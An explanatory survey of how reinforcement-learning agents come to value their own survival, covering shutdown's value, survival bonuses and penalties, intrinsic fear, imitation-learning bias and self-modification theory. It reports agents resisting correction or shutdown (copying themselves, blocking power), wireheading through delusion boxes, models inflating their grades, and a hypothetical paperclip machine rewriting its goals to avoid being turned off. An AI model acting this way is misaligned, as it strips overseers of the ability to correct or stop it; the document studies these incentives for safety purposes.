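| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 41.1 |

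Suppose the agent could get this reduction only by first spending some steps on its defenses, earning no reward and still facing the old risk. It would accept up to 14 such steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ but none at $\gamma = 0.5$.

An agent with a working delusion box does not face this trade-off. It needs only one part of its action to set the box, so it can use the other part to work on its defenses at every step and still receive a reward of 1. Even the small gain at $\gamma = 0.5$ is then enough to make it prefer the safer plan.

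The box also changes which plan is best. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent might have to choose between a dangerous job, which gives a reward of 0.9 with a 10% risk per step, and a safe job, which gives 0.2 with a 1% risk. Without the box, the dangerous job is worth about 4.7 and the safe one about 1.8, so the agent takes the dangerous job. With the box, both jobs give a reward of 1 and only the risk differs. The safe job is then worth about 9.2 and the dangerous one about 5.3, so the agent becomes more cautious although its goals and discount factor are the same.

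Designers who want a cautious agent can also build the reward from the agent's chance of survival. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) starts from the probability that an agent stays alive through a whole series of steps. That probability is the product of the chances of surviving each step, and taking its logarithm gives a sum, which ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. The reward at each step is then the logarithm of the chance of surviving it, which is about −0.105 when the risk of death is 10% and −0.010 when it is 1%. Yoshida tested this on a three-by-three grid, where the agent had a battery that drained by one point per step. One kind of object recharged the battery, and another halved the agent's chance of survival. The agent learned to keep itself alive. Yoshida's reward depends directly on the danger, whereas the agent with the delusion box receives the same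 reward of 1 in safe and dangerous places and avoids danger only because it forecasts fewer of those rewards there.

### Three conditions for the drive

A survival drive appears when reward stops at shutdown, the agent looks ahead, and the rest of its planner is intact. Removing any one of these conditions weakens or eliminates the drive.

**Reward stops at shutdown.** The strength of the drive is proportional to the drop in reward after replacement. If the simpleton kept the box at 1 instead of 0, the original agent would expect full reward whether or not its program was replaced. At $\gamma = 0.99$ every plan would be worth 100, whatever the risk of replacement, and the drive would disappear. It would also disappear if the agent gave shutdown itself a perfect score. If a replacement program earned 0.9 per step forever, cutting the risk of replacement from 10% to 1% would raise the agent's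 value by only 4.1, a tenth of the gain in the table.

The Simpleton Gambit offers an agent more reward if it gives up its abilities. According to LessWrong's entry *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility maximizer would accept, since the offer brings more reward than anything else available. An agent that wrongly believed the offer would do badly, because it could no longer act to recover. If honest work brings 0.5 per step, and the gambit brings 1 per step if it is genuine and nothing if it is not, the agent should accept when it is more than 50% sure that the offer is genuine. A good enough offer would outweigh any attachment such an agent has to its own program.

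**The agent looks ahead.** At $\gamma = 0$ the agent sets its reward to 1 and is indifferent to everything after the current step, as the first row of the table shows. Ring and Orseau mostly use a fixed horizon instead of a discount factor. Their reinforcement-learning agent gives equal weight to every step up to a limit and none to later steps, so a threat just past the limit doesn't affect its choices, however easy the defense. The limit moves forward with the agent, so the agent will eventually respond, but perhaps too late if the defense takes a long time to prepare. A discounting agent with $\gamma$ above zero gives some weight to even a distant threat.

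A short horizon can also prevent the agent from reaching the box. In the grids that Majha and colleagues built, the agent had to walk to the box's tile before it could benefit. The language models that Africa and Ting tested did not need to plan ahead, because they could inflate their grades immediately.

The edit must leave the rest of the planner intact, so that the agent can still forecast what would end its reward and choose actions that prevent it. A learner that makes no forecasts and only repeats what has brought reward cannot develop the drive from its own shutdown, because it never experiences that shutdown. It might avoid low-battery warnings if they had preceded losses of reward that it survived.

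Some planners, including AIXI, forecast well but leave their own decision process out of the forecast. Orseau told Muehlhauser that even such an agent can predict being "killed" in some sense. If an anvil is about to fall on its body, it can foresee losing its sensors and limbs, and with them all further reward, so it would step away. But it cannot foresee a change to the program that chooses its actions, so it would take no precautions against someone about to overwrite its code.

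Damage to memory is harder to detect. Orseau and Ring also studied environments that can rewrite an agent's record of its past, and they said that the agent would generally have difficulty noticing the change. It could still strongly prefer to stay in operation while planning from a false history that omitted the threat it most needed to avoid.

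## What shutdown is worth, and how a survival term changes it

An agent that chooses between staying on and shutting down needs a value for each. In the examples so far, shutdown has been worth zero because the agent received no reward after it. Martin and colleagues show that this value follows from the standard formula for value, even if no designer chose it. A designer can change it by adding a survival term, but the agent may then neglect its task.

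### Death as missing probability

Before each action, the agent's model of the world gives a probability to every input that could come next. These probabilities normally add up to 1, but in the models that AIXI uses they can add up to less. AIXI considers every program that might be generating its inputs, and some of them eventually stop producing them. No algorithm can pick out all such programs in advance, so AIXI cannot exclude them.

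Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of death. If the model gives one input a probability of 0.7 and the only other input 0.2, the remaining 0.1 is the estimated chance that no input arrives.

Another way to represent death is as a state that the agent can never leave, where it receives the same input and the same reward forever. Theorem 5 in the paper shows that the two representations give every policy the same value if the reward in the death state is 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the next input arrives, $r$ the reward it is expected to bring, and $V'$ the value of everything after it. With missing probability, the value is

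$$p\,(r + \gamma V')$$

With a death state, it is

$$p\,(r + \gamma V') + (1-p)\,(0 + \gamma \cdot 0)$$

The second term is zero, so the two values are equal, and the same holds at every later step. The agent therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, although that number appears nowhere in its program. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly.

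### Moving the rewards across zero

Martin and colleagues next consider an agent that knows how its environment works. An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0, because no reward follows it. They assume that at least one other action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has no interesting choice to make.

If no reward is ever negative, that other action must be worth more than 0, so the agent avoids certain death (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every action that might keep the agent running is worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

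Either theorem can apply to the same life. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 0.4 per step is worth $0.4/(1-0.9) = 4$ in total. Subtracting 1 from every living reward makes it −0.6 per step, or −6 in total. Death is still worth 0 unless the designer also gives it a reward of −1 per step.

| Rewards | Value of living | Value of death | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | Live |
| 1 subtracted from living only | −6 | 0 | Die |
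| 1 subtracted from both | −6 | −10 | Live |

This result is unusual because adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's preferences. If every possible future goes on forever, the constant adds the same total to each. But if the agent can die, a constant $c$ adds $c(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$ to a life of $n$ steps, so it affects longer lives more. Multiplying every reward by a positive number still leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, since zero stays at zero.

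Many agents receive both positive and negative rewards. Such an agent compares 0, the value of shutdown, with the best total it can expect from staying alive. Suppose it would receive −1 at each of the next three steps and +1 at every later step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this future is worth 4.58, so the agent stays alive through the bad period. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it is worth −1.5, so the agent prefers shutdown.

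Where zero falls in the reward range also matters for an agent that sets its own reward to the maximum. If the maximum is 1 per step, the agent has a reason to protect itself, since that reward ends at shutdown. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the maximum is 0 per step, so staying on is worth the same as shutdown and the agent is indifferent. This could explain the two outcomes that Everitt and colleagues described for such an agent.

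Both theorems concern certain and immediate death and an ideal agent that no computer could run. Martin and colleagues warn that the agents people build may behave differently. An agent that has to learn about its environment may also misjudge its risk of death, because it becomes more confident that it will survive the longer it lives.

### Ignorance instead of death

Wyeth and Hutter treat the missing probability as ignorance. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's real chance of death. A program that stops making predictions may just be an incomplete hypothesis about a world that continues.

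Under this interpretation, the agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions, each of which assigns the missing probability to possible futures in a different way. The agent needs a rule for scoring a plan against the whole set. Wyeth and Hutter study one such rule, the Choquet integral, which scores a plan using the distribution under which the plan does worst.

If rewards are never negative but can be 0, the worst future is an endless run of zeros. This has the same total reward as death, so the pessimistic rule gives the standard value (Theorem 11). An agent that follows this rule has no belief about dying, but it avoids the missing probability just as strongly as one that fears death in Martin and colleagues' sense.

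The two interpretations differ when the lowest reward is not 0. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

If the missing probability is treated as death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. The pessimistic rule instead assumes that after the gap the agent keeps receiving the lowest possible reward, 1 per step. Wyeth and Hutter note that this raises the value of action 2, which works out to 4/3. A third method, normalization, ignores hypotheses that have stopped predicting and scales up the others until they add up to 1, which removes the danger from the calculation.

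| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death with a value of 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, scored by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalization | 1 | 2 |

The agent stays safe only in the first row. If the interaction really can end, the other two methods lead it to take a bad risk.

The pessimistic rule has an advantage when rewards are negative, because it removes the effect of the reward shift. In the earlier example, suppose the possible rewards run from 0 to 1 before the shift and from −1 to 0 after it. The worst future after the shift brings −1 per step and is worth −10, below the −6 for living, so the agent still prefers to live. Adding a constant to every reward moves the worst reward by the same amount, so it cannot change the order of the agent's preferences.

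Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and accept that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. The death interpretation also remains in use. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, attributes the probability gap to the possibility that an interaction ends. Wyeth and Hutter's analysis still weakens any general claim that negative rewards make an agent seek death, because whether they do depends on how the agent scores a history that breaks off.

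### The same zero in trained systems

Practical learning programs rarely use models with missing probability, but they usually have the same default. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on training fast driving, describes this default in Q-learning, a common method. When a collision ends the run, the standard update drops the estimate of all later reward, so the collision is worth only its immediate reward.

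This default can be enough to make an agent avoid being stopped. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports a test in which an expert could trigger an emergency stop. The researchers set the reward for interventions to zero, but counted no future value after a stop. The trained policy still learned to avoid stops, because losing all the other rewards outweighed everything else, and its success at the task collapsed. The researchers solved this by ending the episode at a stop but still counting the value of the next state, as if the agent could have continued.

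Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) considers robots that lose future reward when they break a safety constraint. Designers commonly also penalize such robots, for example for using too much power. The rule that cuts off future reward also cuts off these penalties, so a robot can reduce them by breaking a constraint. The paper proposes making every part of the reward non-negative and rewarding the robot for using little power instead of penalizing it for using a lot.

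### Three forms of survival term

A designer can also add a survival term explicitly. It can be a bonus for each step the agent survives, a single penalty at shutdown, or a penalty whenever the agent predicts danger.

The bonus is common in robot training. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains simulated humanoids to move, gives a constant reward at every step to discourage the robot from ending an episode early and to keep the total reward positive. A positive total matters because, by Theorem 8, a robot with a negative total would gain by falling over.

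The bonus and the single penalty are two versions of the same incentive. An agent that lives for $n$ steps and receives a bonus $b$ at each of them collects

$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} = \frac{b}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^n\,\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

The first part on the right is the same for every plan, so it cannot affect the agent's choice. The second part is a penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$, discounted by $n$ steps because the agent incurs it just after its last living step. A bonus of $b$ per step therefore produces the same choices as a single shutdown penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a bonus of 0.3 is equivalent to a penalty of 3.

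The equivalence assumes that the agent keeps its discount factor fixed and could run forever. It also implies that giving the agent $b/(1-\gamma)$ at shutdown would cancel the bonus, because every plan would gain the same total and the incentive to survive would disappear. The same calculation restored the order in the reward-shift example, where lowering the reward for living by 1 per step required lowering the reward for death by 10.

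A theorem that Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 covers this more generally. If a designer derives extra rewards from a "potential", a number attached to each state, those rewards leave the best policy unchanged, provided that tasks that can end also meet a further condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a standard way to meet it is to set the potential to zero at every end state. A survival bonus without a matching reward at shutdown breaks this condition, so it can change what the agent does.

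Standard test environments include both survival bonuses and failure penalties. According to *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot called Ant receives a bonus of 1.0 per step, while the two-legged HalfCheetah receives a penalty of 1 when it fails. At $\gamma = 0.99$, Ant's bonus is equivalent to a shutdown penalty of about 100, compared with HalfCheetah's penalty of 1.

Two agents that make the same choices once trained may still learn at different speeds. *ESPO* (2026), a training method that cuts off failing runs early, applies a single penalty at the cutoff rather than a state-dependent penalty at every step, which could bias the agent's value estimates and teach it to avoid the penalty without solving the problem. A penalty that is too small allows unsafe behavior, while one that is too large can slow learning, so *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that makes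 the best policy minimize its chance of reaching an unsafe state.

A penalty on predicted danger can be equivalent to the other two. Suppose the agent always knows the exact probability $q$ that its next step will be fatal, and receives a penalty of $\lambda q$ for taking it. The expected total penalty is the same as for a single penalty of $\lambda$ at death. But if the prediction covers several steps ahead, the agent can be penalized many times for the same danger, even if it escapes. For example, five steps with a predicted risk of 50% add up to a penalty of $2.5\lambda$, whether or not the agent then dies. This form therefore discourages an agent from going near danger as well as from dying.

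### When the bonus displaces the job

A survival term affects how an agent values a task only if the task changes how long the agent is likely to run. Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ can either do a job with a present value of 2 that ends the agent after three steps, or idle forever for no reward. Without a survival term, it does the job.

With a bonus of $b$ per step, the job is worth $2 + 2.71b$ and idling is worth $10b$. Idling wins when

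$$10b > 2 + 2.71b, \quad \text{which gives} \quad b > \frac{2}{7.29} \approx 0.27$$

The bonus that tips the balance depends strongly on how far ahead the agent looks. The following figures keep the job's present value at 2:

| Discount factor | Idling wins if the bonus exceeds | Equivalent shutdown penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.021 | 2.1 |

A far-sighted agent abandons the job for a bonus about a hundredth of the job's value, because it expects to collect that bonus for a very long time. If a designer raised the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 and left the bonus at 0.1, the agent would stop working. The shutdown penalty is a safer way to set the survival term, since a penalty of 1 would keep the agent working in all three rows.

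Idling has no such advantage if the agent can do the job without shortening its life. Both options then earn the same bonus, so the reward for the job decides between them. The bonus also cannot replace a reward for the work. *RLVP* (2026) reports a similar failure with penalties for bad steps along the way. When the researchers removed the reward for the outcome and trained on a penalty alone, task success fell to zero on every run because the agent avoided the penalty by doing nothing useful.

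Making the end too attractive causes the opposite problem. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model that draws an image, revises it over several rounds and decides when to stop. With a penalty of 0.5 for stopping on a wrong image, final accuracy was 82%. The researchers then added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty for editing one that was already correct. This made stopping worthwhile whenever the model was more than 50% sure the image was correct. Accuracy fell to 79%, and in 112 of the 116 failures the model had declared a wrong image finished. The comparison used only one random seed. Stopping also ended only the task, so the result shows how the reward for stopping affects behavior but not how a model would treat its own shutdown.

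### Intrinsic fear

The best-known penalty on predicted danger comes from *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016). The penalty was meant to solve a problem with deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. As a DQN learns to avoid fatal mistakes, those mistakes disappear from its recent training data, so the network forgets that they are bad and starts making them again. A larger penalty for dying doesn't help once the examples are gone.

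Their solution was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that the agent is within a few steps of a catastrophe. The number of steps is called the fear radius. Whenever the agent dies, the program adds the states just before to a permanent set of dangerous examples. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. The program then lowers the agent's value estimate for an action by the predicted danger of the next state times a constant $\lambda$, the fear factor.

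Lipton and colleagues also derived a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of this fear. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the frightened agent's average reward is at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ below the best possible. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it loses at most 0.005. But with $\lambda = 40$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 2, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1. An agent whose job regularly takes it close to danger may therefore lose a lot of reward.

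The first test was a game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player on a hill gets more reward the higher it stands but dies if it goes over the top. An ordinary DQN quickly learned to stay safe, but later began always walking uphill. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped dying within 14 runs.

The radius mattered more in Cart-Pole, where the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. The researchers then used a radius of 20.

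Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The agents with fear earned more reward than ordinary DQNs in all three. In Asteroids they also died less often, and in Freeway they learned to score, which the ordinary agents never did in the time allowed. In Seaquest, the agent with fear scored higher but died about as often as the ordinary one. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the game may have given it a strong incentive to trade lives for points.

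Later researchers tried to predict danger without waiting for the agent to die. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a learned model of the world to look a short distance ahead and heavily penalizes unsafe futures. Its reward function guarantees that an optimal policy never enters an unsafe state, provided the model is accurate enough and the danger becomes visible in time. In simulated control tasks, the method reduced safety violations but did not eliminate them.

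Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, showed that a fear signal meant to keep an agent alive can make it die sooner. Their agent had to find a goal in a simulated street scene where some moves ended the episode without any warning or penalty. Episodes could last up to 150 steps, and an ordinary agent survived for 115 on average. One version of the fear signal reacted to single images and was always slightly negative, even in safe places. Agents trained with it survived for only 61 steps. The signal penalized them at every step, so the best way to stop the penalty was to end the episode, as Theorem 8 predicts.

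A second version compared short sequences of images with examples of dangerous behavior, and applied the penalty only when the match was strong enough. Agents survived an average of 129 steps with a low threshold, 135 with a medium one and 108 with a high one. The agents in all these versions almost never reached the goal, and their average task reward was 0.001 or less. The fear signal could help agents survive longer without making them much better at the task.

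### Survival bias in imitation learning

A survival term can also get into a reward function by accident. In adversarial imitation learning, the designer provides an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward. A program called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. For each action, it estimates the probability $D$ that the expert produced it, and the agent earns more reward when $D$ is higher.

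In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found a flaw in GAIL, a popular method of this kind. A common version of its reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, while the software gives a reward of zero after an episode ends. The agent therefore gains by staying in the episode even if it imitates the expert badly.

To show how strong this effect was, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that gave $D = 0.5$ for every action, making the reward a constant 0.69 per step. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to keep moving without falling over. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations. A good result on such a task may therefore come more from the survival bonus than from imitation.

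The same bonus is harmful when the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, earning about 0.30 for the first move and about 0.48 for the second. An agent that returns to the first state once before finishing earns nothing for the step back, but collects the 0.30 twice. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its total is about 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the expert's direct route.

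They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach a block as fast as possible. With the always-positive reward, the arm failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. An alternative reward, $\log D$, is never positive and has the opposite bias, so agents learn to end the episode early. A third formula can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily detects the agent's clumsy actions. The reward is then mostly negative, and those agents also tended to end episodes early.

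Kostrikov and colleagues solved this by learning the reward for the end from the demonstrations instead of assuming it is zero. They added an explicit end state to each recorded episode, and the discriminator learned a reward for it. Reaching the end earns a high reward if experts usually finish and a low one if they usually keep going. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned the task.

Later studies found the same bias elsewhere. In *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), a GAIL agent that should have landed a spacecraft sometimes hovered at the landing site instead. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that rewards that can be positive or negative overcome both biases. The early failures that Kostrikov and colleagues observed suggest that such rewards are not always enough while the value of ending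 the episode stays fixed at zero.

*DERAIL* (2020) introduced two simple tests for the problem. In both, the agent can either move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first test and −1 in the second. An algorithm biased toward survival does well on the first and badly on the second, so a researcher who ran only the first might mistake the bias for skill.

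*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes two drawbacks of the correction: it turns a task of limited length into an endless one, and it requires extra end states. *LS-IQ* (2023) nevertheless applies the same principle to another imitation method and learns the value of end states instead of setting it to zero. Both methods get their information about what an ending is worth from the expert's demonstrations.

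## Whether an agent would add a survival term and keep it

In the cases so far, any survival term came from a designer, on purpose or by accident. An agent that can rewrite its own utility function could also add one itself. Whether it would do so depends on which values it uses to judge the edit, because an edit that looks good under the new function may look like a loss under the old one.

### Three ways to judge an edit

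The hedonistic agent judges an edit by the values it will have afterwards. Everitt and colleagues define two other agents that use the values they have now. Both give an action $a$ the value

$$Q(h, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma V(h')\,\right]$$

where $u_{\text{now}}$ is the present utility function, which also scores every later step inside $V$. The two agents differ in how they forecast their later actions. An ignorant agent works out $V$ as if its present policy will make every later choice, even if the action replaces that policy. A realistic agent works out $V$ using the policy that the action installs.

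| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | Favors it | Turning into a survival agent |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent | Damaging itself |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | Avoids it | Resisting correction |

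An agent is typically ignorant when its designers assumed that its actions affect only the outside world. An agent could also be ignorant if it accurately models its own editing commands but leaves their effects out of this calculation.

Theorem 15 in the paper compares two plans that take the same actions in the world and differ only in one self-modification. An ignorant agent gives both plans the same value because its forecast leaves out the newly installed policy. The chess agent, for example, would give a knight move the same score with or without the "return 1" edit. It has no reason to seek the edit but might make it by accident.

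By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will also choose actions that are optimal under the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent considers a new policy that would choose a suboptimal action after some input. Because the agent gives every input a positive probability, the new policy is worth strictly less than the current one, and the agent rejects it. The policy it does install is therefore as good as the original, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

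The theorem allows harmless edits, such as one that makes the code faster without changing what it does. Hibbard earlier proved a weaker result, that an agent which edits itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function or discount factor. Everitt and colleagues point out that this also holds for ignorant agents. Theorem 16 rules out harmful edits even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

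The guarantee has several limits, most of which Everitt and colleagues state. It covers only situations that the agent can reach, so an installed policy may act badly elsewhere. It assumes that the agent knows what each edit would do to it, and that neither its utility nor the world's response depends on the edit. It also doesn't cover false inputs, so a chess agent that refuses "return 1" might still alter the chess program to report wins.

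A realistic agent protects its original utility function even when that function is wrong, so it will resist designers who try to correct a mistake. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learns, the agent has an incentive to stop learning. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since exploration usually lowers expected utility.

### What the term costs a realistic agent

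Omohundro (2008) gave an informal version of Theorem 16 before it was proved. *The Basic AI Drives* argues that advanced systems of any design will tend to preserve their utility functions unless designers explicitly counteract this tendency. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a malicious agent talked it into a goal of burning books, it would fail at its original goal and even work against it.

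Such an agent also has an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown. In Omohundro's talk, even a chess robot tries to stop anyone from turning it off. *The shutdown problem* adds that digital agents could copy themselves to new servers or block access to their power source.

A realistic agent has therefore already counted whatever survival contributes to its goals. A survival term adds credit for survival that contributes nothing to them. In the simplest case, the agent must choose between two plans:

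- The risky plan yields 10, followed by a 50% chance of shutdown.
- The safe plan yields 4, with no risk of shutdown.

Nothing that happens later matters to the agent, so it takes the risky plan. If it has added a shutdown penalty of 15, the risky plan is worth $10 - 0.5 \times 15 = 2.5$, so the agent chooses the safe plan, which is worth 6 less by its original values.

The penalty changes the choice only if it exceeds 12. A smaller one would be harmless here, and the agent could add it under Theorem 16, but would gain nothing by doing so. It could also do harm later. If the agent faced the same risky plan and a safe plan worth 9, any penalty above 2 would make it choose the safe plan, which is worth 1 less. An agent that expects many close decisions will therefore expect even a small survival term to make some of its choices worse.

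The survival term also doesn't help when survival would bring the agent later reward. Let $F$ be that reward. The safe plan is then worth $4 + F$ and the risky one $10 + 0.5F$, so the agent already chooses safety whenever $F$ exceeds 12, and a penalty of 15 changes nothing. If $F$ is 8, the risky plan is better, by 14 to 12, but the penalty would make the agent choose the safe one. The term is therefore either redundant or harmful for an agent that forecasts well and will keep its present values.

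### A patch for a short horizon

An agent has a better reason to add the term if its later self will neglect the future. Suppose survival brings 20 later. The present agent values the safe plan at 24 and the risky plan at 20. But its later self, which will make the choice, has a short horizon and ignores the 20. It values the safe plan at 4 and the risky plan at 10, so it chooses the risky plan, which has an expected value 4 lower by the present agent's valuation.

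A shutdown penalty of 20 corrects this. The later self then values the risky plan at $10 - 0.5 \times 20 = 0$ and chooses the safe plan, which is still worth 4. Any penalty above 12 would have worked in this case, but 20 equals the reward that the later self neglects, so the safe plan leads by 4, as it does in the present agent's calculation.

This works only if the present agent and its later self weigh the future differently, which they don't if the discount factor stays constant. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 20 four steps after the choice is worth 1.25 when the agent chooses, far below the 12 that would justify the safe plan. Ten steps earlier, all the values being compared are smaller by the same factor, so the agent already prefers the risk and has no reason to stop its later self from taking it. The same holds for a longer horizon. Hibbard's proof assumes a constant discount factor,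 and such an agent does not make itself more far-sighted.

Other ways of discounting do produce a conflict. In hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often use to describe human impatience, a reward at a delay of $d$ steps has a weight of $1/(1+d)$. The following figures again place the 20 four steps after the choice:

| Steps before the choice | Value of the safe plan | Value of the risky plan |
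|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.70 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 0 | 8 | 12 |

Ten steps ahead, this agent prefers the safe plan but foresees that it will change its mind. A shutdown penalty above 8 would keep it on the safe plan. It has to add the penalty more than five steps in advance, because after that it no longer wants to commit to the safe plan.

A conflict can also arise without hyperbolic discounting. The agent may know that a coming update will shorten its horizon, or it may be writing the utility function of a successor that can plan only a few steps ahead.

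### Lengthening the horizon instead

If the later self's problem is a short horizon, the direct fix is to lengthen that horizon. A later self that counted the 20 in full would choose the safe plan without a survival term. It would also adapt when circumstances change, which a fixed penalty cannot do. The table compares the two fixes when the safe plan still yields 4 and the risk of shutdown is still 50%.

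| Risky plan yields | Survival brings later | Choice with a longer horizon | Choice with a penalty of 20 | Loss caused by the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | Safe | Safe | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | Risky | Safe | 3.5 |
| 30 | 60 | Safe | Risky | 4 |

In the second row, the agent's work is nearly finished, so the penalty makes it too cautious. In the third, it would lose more than the penalty accounts for, so it is too reckless.

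The shutdown penalty also covers only one kind of future loss. A short-sighted agent might still sell tools it will need next week or skip repairs, as long as neither decision led to shutdown soon. The penalty must also come soon enough to affect the agent's choice. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a penalty of 20 that falls ten steps after the choice is discounted to about 0.02. A penalty on predicted danger could solve this problem if the prediction extended further ahead than the agent's own planning.

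An agent might still prefer the penalty, for instance if it can edit its utility function but not its planner. Planning further ahead takes more computation, and forecasts of the distant future may be too poor to justify it. A longer horizon also changes every other trade-off between the present and the future, whereas a penalty affects only those that involve shutdown. The penalty is a reasonable choice when shutdown is the main thing the later self would neglect and the value of the agent's future is fairly stable.

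### When a change of goals serves the old goals

In the previous case, the agent changes its goals to correct its later self. It may also do so to influence someone else. Omohundro's talk lists three exceptions to his claim that agents preserve their utility functions:

- **The function refers to its own stored form.** His example is an agent whose utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. Its best plan is to overwrite that function. Omohundro considers this case obscure and doubts that designers would want such a system.
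- **The function takes up a lot of storage.** The agent might delete parts that it never expects to use. He thinks this unlikely too.
- **Another agent can see the function.** An agent might add a value for revenge, even revenge that costs it something, and show this to a potential attacker. He credits the idea to Carl Shulman.

Each of these breaks one of Theorem 16's assumptions, so none contradicts it. In the first, utility depends on the edit itself. In the other two, the edit changes what happens in the world, by freeing memory or by changing an opponent's behavior.

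Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the third exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. They argue that an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to produce better results as judged by its current one. This will usually also require that the agent cares how others treat it and that others can at least partly observe its utility function.

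Miller and colleagues argue that an agent sometimes has to edit its goals to serve them best. This is their reply to the objection that the agent could just change its behavior and keep its goals. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner and a gun will shoot you, and then destroy everything you value, unless your utility function changes. Acting as if it had changed would not help, because the villain can read the real one.

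The main example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its programmers become worried and consider turning it off. It could promise to look after their welfare, but it would break the promise as soon as shutdown was no longer a threat, and the programmers would probably realize this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. It considers faking the change but decides it would be too likely to get caught.

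Adding a survival term can easily raise an agent's expected output. Suppose a machine would make 100 paperclips if it survived, but has only a 10% chance of surviving. Its expected output is 10 paperclips. If adding the term halves the number it would make but raises its chance of survival to 90%, its expected output is 45.

The machine in this story changes its goals to survive, but it doesn't add a survival term. Adding one would probably be a bad way to reassure the programmers, since they would have one more reason to turn off a machine that values its own operation for its own sake. The term would also make the agent easier to blackmail. If nothing later matters to the agent, it would give up nothing to prevent shutdown without the term, but with a shutdown penalty of 15 it would give up anything worth less than 15. Miller and colleagues expect an agent to make the opposite kind of edit,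 adding a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail.

An agent could still benefit from a survival term that others can see. Suppose the first example, where nothing later matters, also includes a partner who needs the agent to be around next year. The partner offers 8 in advance if it can be sure that the agent will choose the safe plan. A promise alone isn't credible, because once the agent has the payment, it does better with the risky plan. If the partner can read the agent's utility function, adding a shutdown penalty of 15 makes the promise credible. By its old values, the agent then gets $4 + 8 = 12$, which is 2 more than the 10 it would have received from the risky plan.

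Commitments made through self-modification can also backfire. Miller and colleagues describe two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that edits itself to find anything less than $80 terrible will probably get its $80. If both agents make this edit, neither gets anything. Two agents that had each made themselves unwilling to back down over survival could reach a similar deadlock.

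Miller and colleagues do not treat wireheading as an exception, because in their view an agent that inflates its own measure of success never had the goal its designers intended. Its goal was always a high number, and it found an easier way to get one. On this reading, a hedonistic agent is also faithful to its goal, which is to have high scores later, whatever produces them.

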